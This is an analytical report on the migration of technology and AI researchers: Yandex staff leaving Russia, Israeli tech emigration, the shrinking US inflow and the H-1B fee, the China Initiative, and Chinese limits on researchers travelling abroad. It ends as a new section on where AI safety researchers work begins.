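Yandex, Russia's leading search company, belonged to a Dutch parent, Yandex N.V. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, told the Financial Times that half of the top managers and 10% of the developers were outside Russia "when all this happened", according to a repost of the interview by Eulerpool. Hundreds of employees fled to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and many later moved to Israel or Europe. Globes' *They fled Russia to make a perfect restart* describes how Volozh and Roman Chernin, another Yandex executive, helped them get visas, housing, schools and jobs. Italy refused to give the company's staff work visas, so some who had reached Milan and Rome moved on to Amsterdam.

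Not all the managers at Yandex agreed that people should leave. According to The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management*, Tigran Khudaverdyan went abroad briefly, then returned to Moscow to run the company because he thought that it would fall apart without him and that too many people depended on it.

In February 2024 Yandex's parent company, Yandex N.V., agreed to sell its Russian business to a group of the business's managers and Russian investors. The sale covered more than 95% of the company's revenue and about 95% of its assets and employees, according to Yandex N.V. (2024). Russia allowed owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell only at a discount of at least 50%. By the time the sale closed in July, the parent had received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares, according to Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment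 of its Russia-based businesses*.

After the sale, Yandex's parent company kept about 1,300 employees, a data centre in Finland and four young businesses, including Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. The Bell reports that more than 1,000 of those employees had left Russia since the war began. The search engine, its users, their data and the brand went to the new owners. The parent company could use Yandex's technology only under temporary licences, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the company could not build similar services anywhere for five years.

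Even so, the part that left has done well. Now called Nebius, it signed AI deals in late 2025 worth nearly $20 billion with Microsoft and $3 billion with Meta, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Experienced engineers made this possible, but so did its cash and the data centre it already had in Finland. Engineers who left without those assets would have had a much harder time.

The threat of emigration may also have helped those who stayed. About 26,000 Yandex employees remained in Russia, and Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin’s Russia Is Far From Over* (2024) suggests that the government decided against nationalising the company because it feared more of them would leave. This is a columnist's interpretation, but it is plausible, since a technology company is worth little to a state without the people who can run it.

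### How many technology workers left Israel

About 8,300 technology workers, or 2.1% of the total, left Israel for a year or more between October 2023 and July 2024, according to the *2025 High-Tech Employment Status Report* (2025) from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology companies. Before the war, from May to December 2022, an average of 479 left each month, according to The Times of Israel's *Local tech workforce shrinks for the first time in a decade*. At that rate, about 4,800 would have left over the same ten months, so the excess was about 3,500 people, or just under 1% of the workforce.

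The Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026) gives monthly figures for long-term departures. The war wasn't the only cause of these departures, which normally peak in summer, before the school year.

| Technology workers leaving long-term, per month | July and August (average) | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 610 | 407 |
| 2023 | 867 | 1,207 |
| 2024 | 944 | 434 |

More than three-quarters of the rise in summer departures between 2022 and 2024 had happened by the summer of 2023, after the Israeli government announced a plan to overhaul the courts but before the war. The attack of 7 October caused a sharp jump, but by October 2024 departures had fallen almost to their October 2022 level. The figures for the later years are probably a little low because they leave out people who entered the industry after the 2022 census.

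The number of technology workers leaving for at least three months fell from 7,772 in January 2024 to 5,232 in November 2025. The Authority infers from this that long-term departures fell in 2025 but stayed above their pre-war level. It did not measure returns, so it is unclear how many of the 8,300 have come back.

For Israelis in general, the Central Bureau of Statistics counted 124,100 emigrants and 36,000 returners between October 2024 and July 2026, according to IsraelInfo's *ЦСБ*. In the latest year emigration fell from 79,000 to 57,000, while returns stayed at about 21,000. These figures don't give a return rate, because some of the returners had left long before the war. They also run about a year late, since the bureau counts people as emigrants only after they spend most of a year abroad.

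The decline may partly reflect recent immigrants, such as Russians and Ukrainians who had arrived in 2022 and then moved on. Tel Aviv University's *Emigration from Israel Remains at Record Levels, New TAU Study Finds* (2026) left out immigrants who had lived in Israel for less than three years and found almost no decline. By its count, 90,922 people left for at least three months in 2025, compared with 91,499 in 2024 and about 60,000 a year in the 2010s. It estimated that 45,000 to 50,000 of those who left in 2025 would stay away for a year or more.

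Recent Israeli emigrants had earned about 50% more than the average income before they left, while those who left up to 2019 had earned about the average. Wrobel, in *Emigration of doctors, engineers, other highly educated Israelis hits record high*, reports these figures from an Israel Tax Authority study, which could not determine whether the war, the political conflict or changes in work since the pandemic were responsible. The share of adult emigrants in their 40s and 50s rose from 13% to about 20% in a decade. Soviet scientists who emigrated tended to be young, but an engineer whose employer has a foreign office can move in mid-career without starting again.

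The most alarming figures on Israeli academics count people who left before October 2023, so they provide little evidence about the war's effect. In 2024, 11.9% of people with Israeli doctorates had lived abroad for at least three years, according to Ynet's *Brain drain deepens as more Israeli academics leave and fewer return*. In computer science the share was 22% in 2023, according to Ynet's *Israel’s brain drain deepens as young, educated citizens leave in growing numbers*. A more relevant finding from the bureau is that since 2023, for the first time in many years, more graduates have left Israel than have returned. This is partly because fewer came home, with a particularly sharp drop in 2023.

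### Soldiers, transfers and foreign money

In the short run, reserve duty took far more people away from Israeli technology companies than emigration did. In the first weeks of the war, the army called up about 10% of these companies' staff on average, according to CTech's *Survey*. That is nearly five times the share of technology workers who left the country over the first ten months.

War with Iran in March 2026 caused even more disruption. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026) questioned 637 executives that month. At 48% of companies, more than a quarter of the staff were absent because of reserve duty, closed schools or security restrictions. Some 31% of companies were considering moving activity abroad, and another 9% had considered and rejected the idea. The worst-affected companies were the most likely to be considering a move. However, the executives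 were surveyed in the third week of the war and may feel differently once it ends.

Israeli technology companies had been shifting jobs abroad for years before the war. Private companies had 69% of their employees in Israel in 2019 and 62% in March 2026. The share fell by 6.6 percentage points in research and development and by 9.6 points among senior executives, many of whose posts moved to the United States. The decline was slow and steady, so war can't be the main explanation. Companies also had other reasons to move jobs, since sales staff need to be near customers and programmers are cheaper in Eastern Europe.

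Employers with offices abroad also gave people a quick way to leave. Israeli staff at Google, Microsoft and Intel can often transfer to another country (Fortune, 2024). In an Israeli industry association's survey, 53% of multinational companies reported more requests to relocate (The Algemeiner, *Israel's Tech Sector Says More Staff Seek Relocation Abroad*). Among technology companies in general, 35% reported more requests in the second half of 2025, but only 19% reported more actual moves.

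Foreign investors kept putting money into Israel. Venture capital investment rose by 30% in 2025, and 70% of it came from abroad. Sales and stock market listings of Israeli technology companies reached a record $84 billion, so Israeli engineers still had well-paid jobs to stay for. But research and development jobs fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first drop in a decade. The Authority suggests that AI tools and hiring abroad may have contributed.

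### Speed and remote work

In Russia, workers left before their employers did. By June 2022, four months after the invasion, 7.4% of the developers listed a new country, two-thirds of the total Wachs found in November. Yandex took more than two years to complete its split, although its parent was already Dutch. In Israel, workers more often moved through their employers, and departures rose gradually except in October 2023.

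One reason for the difference may be that Russians had more to fear from waiting. Many men expected conscription, and other countries were discussing tighter visa rules for Russians. Israelis could mostly still leave later if things got worse. Itai Ater, who co-wrote the Tel Aviv University study, said in August 2026 that many were waiting for the result of the coming election, according to Globes' *Emigration from Israel remains at peak levels* (2026). Ater, who also leads a group of economists that campaigns on Israeli democracy, was giving his impression rather than survey results.

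Programmers who could work remotely still had reasons to emigrate. Remote work doesn't protect anyone from conscription or missiles, and Russian freelancers risked losing foreign clients if they stayed. In Israel, 87% of the companies surveyed in March 2026 reported delays to products or development, and about 35% said flight restrictions had seriously affected them by preventing meetings with customers or investors.

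Remote work is probably more useful to people who have already left, because it lets them keep their old jobs or projects. A Russian developer who moved to Tbilisi may still work for a company in Moscow. Wachs's data don't show how many kept such jobs, so the share of developers who left Russia may overstate how much labour its companies lost.

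## Where are AI researchers moving now?

The United States has more AI researchers than any other country with comparable data. More still arrive than leave, but the net gain has shrunk to a few hundred people a year. Since January 2025, Donald Trump's government has cut research funding and tried to make skilled foreigners much more expensive to hire. This makes the country a test of how researchers respond to a crisis milder than war or conscription.

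### A smaller inflow to the United States

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That means that for every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 did in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

The chart behind that claim shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), although the wording suggests a count of arrivals. The net gain peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, so 26 is presumably a monthly figure, equal to about 312 people a year. The values for 2017 and 2024 can be calculated from the percentages.

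| US net gain of AI researchers | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People a month | 236 | 325 | 130 | 26 |
| Relative to 2017 | 100 | 137 | 55 | 11 |

About two-thirds of the fall from the 2022 peak therefore came before Trump returned to office. The consulting firm BCG (2025) also found that the flow of technology workers to the United States began to decline more than two years before his new policies. BCG attributed most of this decline to weak hiring by American technology companies and less migration worldwide.

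Net flow can exaggerate a change in arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive each month and 870 leave, a net gain of 130. If arrivals drop to 896 and departures stay the same, the net gain falls by 80%, to 26, although arrivals have fallen by only about 10%. The net figure alone can't show whether the drop in arrivals was this small or much larger.

Either way, a smaller inflow does not mean that researchers are leaving in large numbers. The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than four times as many as India (50,460) or Germany (48,520). Even if it began to lose people as fast as it gained them in 2022, the total would shrink by less than 2% a year, not counting new graduates.

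The figures come from Zeki, a data company that tracks 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. They cover 21 countries, not including China. The countries' net flows for 2025 add up to four people, so the figures apparently include only moves among those 21, and a researcher who came from Iran or Russia would not count as an arrival. Zeki also relies on career histories that people often update late. Stanford HAI explains that Zeki assumes people have not moved until their profiles show it. The data therefore probably miss many recent moves in both directions, which would push the latest net figure towards zero. Some of the 80% fall may disappear once people update their profiles.

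LinkedIn data in the same Stanford HAI report also show that the United States was a net importer of AI workers in 2025, gaining 1.22 for every 10,000 LinkedIn members.

### Did Germany gain AI researchers while France lost them?

*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a report for the Berlin think tank Interface, counts how many AI workers each country had, not how many moved. It compares snapshots from April 2024 and September 2025 of public professional profiles collected by the company Revelio Labs. The later snapshot covers 616 million people, of whom the report identifies about 1.6 million as AI professionals. A language model sorted these professionals into three tiers, with researchers and engineers who work on deep learning and similar methods at the top.

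Science|Business (2026) reports how the top tier changed in several countries. Its figures look very different from Zeki's.

| Country | Change in AI researchers and engineers, April 2024 to September 2025 (Interface) | Net flow of AI authors and inventors in 2025, in people (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | +117% | 0 |
| Netherlands | +87% | −22 |
| Germany | +65% | −29 |
| Spain | +38% | +31 |
| Sweden | +28% | −7 |
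| France | −45% | +1 |

Germany's AI workforce can grow even as it loses people to other countries, because people also enter the field at home. By Interface's count, the number of AI researchers and engineers in Germany rose from about 10,300 to just over 17,000. Across all three tiers, the share of its AI professionals with a German degree rose from 46% to 49.8%. If the same shares held in the top tier, people with German degrees accounted for about 3,700 of the 6,700 added. Many of the other 3,000 may already have been in Germany as students or programmers. Zeki assigns people to countries by their jobs, so someone who came from India to study and then took a first research job in Munich might never be counted as an arrival.

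The two sources also count different people, since Zeki's German total is almost three times Interface's. A net loss of 29 people out of 48,520 is close to zero, and in LinkedIn's data, Germany had a small net gain of 0.17 AI workers per 10,000 members.

Even so, a rise of 65% or 87% in 17 months is hard to believe. When Interface tested its language model on 100 profiles that people had already classified, the model got 80% right. Pal and colleagues consider totals for whole countries more reliable than individual classifications, which is reasonable as long as the model makes the same kinds of mistakes each time, but it may not. Germany had more than 75,000 software and data professionals in the tier below. If the share of them that the model misclassified as AI researchers rose from 2% to 6%, Germany's count would rise by 3,000 without anyone moving or changing jobs. This could happen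 if ordinary programmers began to mention language models in their profiles.

France's 45% loss is even less plausible. France issued 7.9% fewer long-term talent visas in 2025, and Schneider told Science|Business that employers there were hiring less. But fewer arrivals can't explain a loss that large. Nearly half of the people already there would have had to emigrate, change jobs or drop out of the data. Zeki found no net emigration, and Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026) names France as the largest net destination in Europe for American technology workers. France may well have become less attractive, but changes in profiles or in how the model classified them probably account for much of the fall.

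### Fewer people are crossing the Atlantic

More technology workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, according to Revelio Labs, though Science|Business calls the margin very small. Moves in both directions have declined since 2023, but moves to the United States have declined more. Europe's new advantage thus seems to come mainly from fewer people leaving for America. Interface applies the finding to AI workers, but Revelio's analysis covers technology workers in general.

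Europe's net gain of technology workers from the rest of the world halved from 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024, according to Sifted (2025). BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) found that about 2.4 million highly skilled people moved between countries in the year to August 2025, 8.5% fewer than the year before. The American share of these moves rose by 2.4 percentage points, while Germany's share of AI workers fell slightly. BCG (2026) reported a 19% drop in international moves among people with PhDs, and a shift from English-speaking countries towards continental Europe.

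One figure suggests that more people are leaving the United States. Among Americans and foreigners there who changed jobs, the share who took work abroad rose from 2.7% at the end of 2021 to 6% at the end of 2025, according to Revelio data reported by CBS News. The figures include people who moved abroad but worked remotely for an American company. The share can also rise without more people leaving, if fewer people change jobs within the United States.

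### The $100,000 visa fee

On 19 September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with certain new petitions for H-1B skilled-worker visas. Filing fees had ranged from about $960 to $7,595, according to the law firm Ogletree. The order applied to people who would get their visas at a consulate abroad, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026), but Interface describes it as also covering extensions.

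Courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, according to the law firm Fragomen. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had also sued, finding that the administration had exceeded its authority. Four days later the government could charge the fee again while it asked an appeals court to suspend his ruling, according to the University of Michigan International Center (2026). The appeals court refused on 24 July, and the fee became unenforceable about ten months after it was introduced.

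The government kept trying to charge employers for H-1B visas. It proposed a new fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, according to *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), on the blog Bureaucracy Times. In September, Trump extended his original order for another year (Jacob, 2026, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*). The courts were still blocking the order, and the administration added other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). In late September 2026, employers therefore did not have to pay, but they could not be sure that this would last.

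The fee made it more expensive to hire someone from abroad, but it gave foreigners who already had jobs in the United States little direct reason to leave. It equals about nine months' pay for a typical American software developer. A frontier AI company that offers top researchers millions can afford that, but for a university it would more than double the first-year cost of a typical postdoc. We can't tell from existing migration data how many hires the fee prevented, because Interface took its second snapshot in the month Trump announced it, and most of Zeki's 2025 data must come from before then.

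A shortage of foreign students could eventually do more harm. Pal and colleagues report that student arrivals fell by 46% from India and 26% from China in a year. Foreigners without permanent residence earn 67% of American master's degrees in AI-related software subjects, and most who take computer science doctorates have tended to stay. Employers will not notice the drop until the missing students would have graduated.

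### Thinking of leaving and actually leaving

In 2025, 75% of the scientists who responded to a poll by the journal *Nature* said they were considering leaving the United States. People who were angry or worried were probably more likely to respond, and considering a move is not a commitment to make one. Foreign PhD graduates' plans to stay have been a much better guide to what they later did, but those graduates had to choose their next job anyway.

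There is no national count of scientists who have left since the cuts began, according to an Associated Press report, Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026). It describes several kinds of evidence:

- A study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) asked early-career biomedical scientists about their plans. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in the United States than they remembered being six months earlier. This again measures intentions, and their current mood may have coloured their memories.
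- The American Institute of Physics found that people who earned physics doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. These are actual departures. But new graduates have no laboratory to abandon, and some were presumably foreign students who would have gone home anyway.
- A business coalition that campaigns for research funding found that more than half of American states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes. As few as 26 departures could make that true.
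- Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities said that almost any university's head of research could name "one or two top faculty" who had left. If each of the association's 70 or so members had lost two, that would be about 140 professors.

The Associated Press also interviewed people who had left the United States. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, watched colleagues lose grants and worried about her own climate-related research. She was already concerned about gun violence and school safety, and she moved to Helsinki with her husband and daughter. Christine Stawitz left the US government's ocean and weather agency after managers asked her to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites. She now works as a research software engineer in Birmingham, England.

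Departures have clearly increased in some fields, but by far less than the *Nature* poll might suggest. One limit is the number of jobs abroad. The European Union has launched a scheme worth nearly $600 million to attract researchers, and France, Britain, Japan, Australia and the United Arab Emirates also have schemes, according to BCG. If each recruit needed $2 million for a salary, staff and equipment, the EU's money would pay for about 300 people.

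### University scientists and company staff

Most of this evidence concerns people who depend on public money. A biologist whose federal grant is cancelled may be unable to pay students or run a laboratory, and a foreign university with steady funding solves that problem. Researchers at AI companies don't need grants. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, and universities alone produced one.

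University AI researchers can lose grants too, but many could take a better-paid job at an American company instead of emigrating. Such moves would weaken university research, and perhaps the training of students, but wouldn't appear in migration figures. The physicists and biomedical scientists in the American studies have fewer such alternatives, so AI researchers probably emigrate at lower rates than they do.

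Company staff have more reason to worry about visas, layoffs and politics than about research budgets. Schneider told Science|Business that she had spoken to technology workers who wanted to transfer from their employer's American office to a European one. According to Revelio Labs, technology workers who move to Europe tend to be mid-career or senior and usually accept lower pay. In Israel, more companies had a rise in relocation requests than in actual relocations. The same may be true in the United States, but nobody appears to have counted requests or relocations among American AI researchers.

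Europe could not close its gap with the United States in AI talent just by bringing its own researchers home. About 60% of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers work in the United States, and only a fifth of those come from continental Europe, according to Fortune (2025). If all of these roughly 240 people returned, the United States would still have about 48% of the top 2,000. At companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, fewer than one in a hundred AI specialists took a first degree in the EU.

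## What happens to AI researchers who come from a rival country?

A country at peace can drive out foreign scientists because it distrusts the country they came from. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who moved to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on rockets for the American military. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance, accusing him of having been a Communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his luggage and locked him up for about two weeks. The immigration service then ordered his deportation, but the government kept him in California for five years so that his military knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, during talks with China about the citizens each side was holding, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

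Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1949, so the United States could probably have kept him if it had not suspected him. China's gain is harder to judge. The first ballistic missile it tested, in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet one, though China might have built missiles more slowly without him. Qian was also not typical, since most of the several thousand Chinese students and scholars in the United States in 1949 stayed.

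### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and two dozen of them were charged. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, who was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and the department ended the initiative in early 2022.

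Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest and did not use a random sample. They warn that the results probably exaggerate the initiative's effect.

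Far fewer scientists left the United States than considered leaving. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports figures from the same team, which used publications to track scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. Moves there therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760, while moves to other countries less than doubled.

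Departures rose by 75% after the initiative began, but they had been rising before it. ICAS, a Washington think tank on US–China relations, puts the number for 2015 at about 1,400, so departures had grown by about 9% a year since 2010. At that rate, about 2,400 people would have left in 2021 anyway. But a 75% rise to 2,621 implies that only about 1,500 left in 2018, so departures seem to have levelled off and then jumped. The initiative probably pushed some people out, but China's growing research budgets may account for most of the increase since 2010.

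### Effects on research

The effects on people who stayed are better documented. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations of undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had written papers with scientists in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

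The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on Chinese collaborators. Citations could have fallen because the work got worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it, and the study can't show which. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of those two nearly closed the laboratory. Others had not been investigated but avoided new projects with China, even when they thought such projects had produced their best work.

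*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to study students. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who did enter became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries, a shift that better Chinese universities would not explain. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

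Flynn and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived hostility. The changes began around 2016, before the main policies, and extended to ethnically Chinese people from other countries and probable Chinese Americans. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, and earlier research had found no increase in visa refusals that could explain the fall. However, a hostile mood is difficult to separate from the expectation of hostile policies, and students in 2016 may have correctly anticipated the policies that followed.

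China's researchers suffered too. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by 6% and their papers in top journals by about 9%, relative to the second group. Flynn and colleagues found little or no loss of output among researchers in China who had merely relied on American papers. The difference makes sense because a scientist in Shanghai can still read a paper from Boston but can't easily replace a co-author there. This break was also much milder than the one during the First World War.

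### How many Chinese AI researchers have stayed?

The United States depends heavily on China for AI researchers. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. The sample included 100 people with a first degree from China who were studying or working at an American institution.

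Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. Only about 2% had left per year, even though the period included the China Initiative, the pandemic and the start of Donald Trump's second term. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79% to 92%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly found that nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years.

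Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by the location of their headquarters. Someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would therefore count as having stayed in the United States, and someone who joined a Chinese company's office in California would count as having left. The number who live in the United States could differ somewhat from their figure.

America seems less able to attract new researchers than it was. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, Chinese institutions' share of the sampled authors rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Part of this shift comes from the growth of Chinese AI research, but the 2022 study also found that more Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China.

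A drop in arrivals can matter more than a rise in departures. Suppose a country has 1,000 Chinese AI researchers, 23 of whom leave each year while 60 arrive. If arrivals fall by 15%, nine fewer come each year, a loss that would go unreported in the news. Departures would have to rise by almost 40% to cause the same loss.

### Who built DeepSeek?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised American investors in January 2025 with a cheap model that could reason well. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, used OpenAlex, a free database of publications, to look up the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. OpenAlex had career data for 201 of them. More than half (111) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American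 institution at some point, most of them for just one year.

Some of those American careers look wrong. The affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston and a maker of fuel cells. The database also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied and built his business in Hangzhou. The most likely explanation is that the database merged people with the same name. If so, fewer than 49 of the authors had worked or studied in America. That would strengthen the finding that China can train such researchers itself, but weaken Zegart and Johnston's argument that American universities are training China's AI workforce.

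The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, after two more papers had brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions and 80 had some link to the United States. Most of those 80 were in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no less likely to have returned.

A sample of DeepSeek's authors is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave America. Anyone who writes papers for a company in Hangzhou probably lives in China, so the sample will consist mostly of people who returned or never left. Similarly, a study of Chinese staff at Google's headquarters would find that nearly everyone had stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and followed them over time, which is the right way to measure a stay rate.

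### Visible returns

Returns from the United States have nevertheless become more noticeable. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, reporting for CNN in 2025, counted at least 85 scientists who had left jobs in the United States for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024. More than half had moved in 2025, and over half a dozen worked on AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), more than a dozen prominent Chinese scientists made the same move between the start of 2026 and early September.

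These numbers are compatible with a high stay rate. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about 1.7% of researchers moved to Chinese institutions each year. If 10,000 similar people worked in the United States, about 170 would move each year. That would be enough for a news story every other day, even though more than 98% stayed.

The few who go back can also be unusually important. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 for a very well-funded institute in Beijing, and suspicion in America gave him another reason to leave.

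It is less clear that the best scientists are generally the most likely to return. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a study of elite journals, which found that the number of scientists moving to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Over that period, stronger scientists in the United States became more likely to return relative to weaker ones, but almost all the shift was in chemistry. The journals covered chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so the study would miss most AI research.

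Pay packages in Silicon Valley are still often two or three times those at large Chinese technology companies, according to Times Higher Education, though Chinese firms are catching up. Semafor reports that one Chinese robotics start-up advertised a salary of $18 million for a chief scientist.

### China's limits on leaving

China has made it harder for its own AI researchers to go abroad. Some of the restrictions are in published rules, while others are known only from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

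| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Leading AI staff at private companies need official approval to travel abroad | Unnamed sources |
| 1 June | Limits on sending technical staff abroad, or training people there, in connection with prohibited exports | Published rules, in force from 1 July |
| 15 September | Exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological security | Published rules |
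| 28 September | Some executives' spouses and children also need approval | Unnamed sources |

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) was the first report of the restrictions and named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Reuters repeated the story in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to national priorities, not just by job title (Business Today, 2026). The rules of 1 June concern companies' investments abroad, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes the rules' wording on technical staff.

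The September rules gave the government an explicit legal basis for stopping people at the border, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported on the day they took effect. They also cover people who break technology export rules, according to Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security Concerns* (2026). The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules were aimed at technology companies' executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign firms, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce them. No published figures show how many AI researchers have been refused permission to travel.

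Bloomberg's sources linked the government's worries to Manus, a Chinese AI company that Meta bought for $2 billion before Beijing forced it to undo the deal. They also expected the list of restricted people to grow. If a family needs permission even for a short trip, an executive can't quietly send a spouse and children ahead, as some people do when a crisis worsens.

Such limits could keep researchers in China, but they could also discourage others from returning. Suppose a researcher in California thinks a job in Beijing has a 70% chance of working out, which would be worth 1 to her. If it goes badly and she can leave, she loses 1, so the move is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If she can't leave, she loses 4 instead, so the move is worth 0.7 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.5, and she stays in California. The most accomplished researchers have the most reason to worry about this, because they are the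 most likely to need permission to leave. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious young people might also leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

### Scrutiny in the United States

The United States has no comparable system of travel permits for AI staff. A researcher at a private company, even one who works on the most advanced models, can ordinarily resign and take a job abroad, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs points out. But export controls can require an employer to get a licence before sharing certain technology with a foreign employee.

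In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding's case is much closer to the China Initiative's stated purpose than most of the cases the initiative brought against academics, and it shows that theft is a real risk for AI companies.

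In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Neither statement changed the rules for people already employed at frontier AI companies, but announcements can affect people's plans even when the government doesn't carry them out. According to ICAS, a recent survey found Chinese students in American science and engineering programmes roughly split between planning to stay and planning to go home. Of the Chinese citizens who completed American doctorates in these fields between 2005 and 2015, about 87% had said they would stay.

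## Where is AI safety research done, and who employs the researchers?

About two-thirds of the technical staff at dedicated AI safety organisations work for employers based in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. The largest teams belong to AI companies, nonprofits and the British government, but university groups and small start-ups also employ many researchers. Other people, including a growing number in China, publish safety research without working for a safety organisation. Counting staff therefore makes the field look much smaller and more concentrated than counting papers does.

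### How many people work on it?

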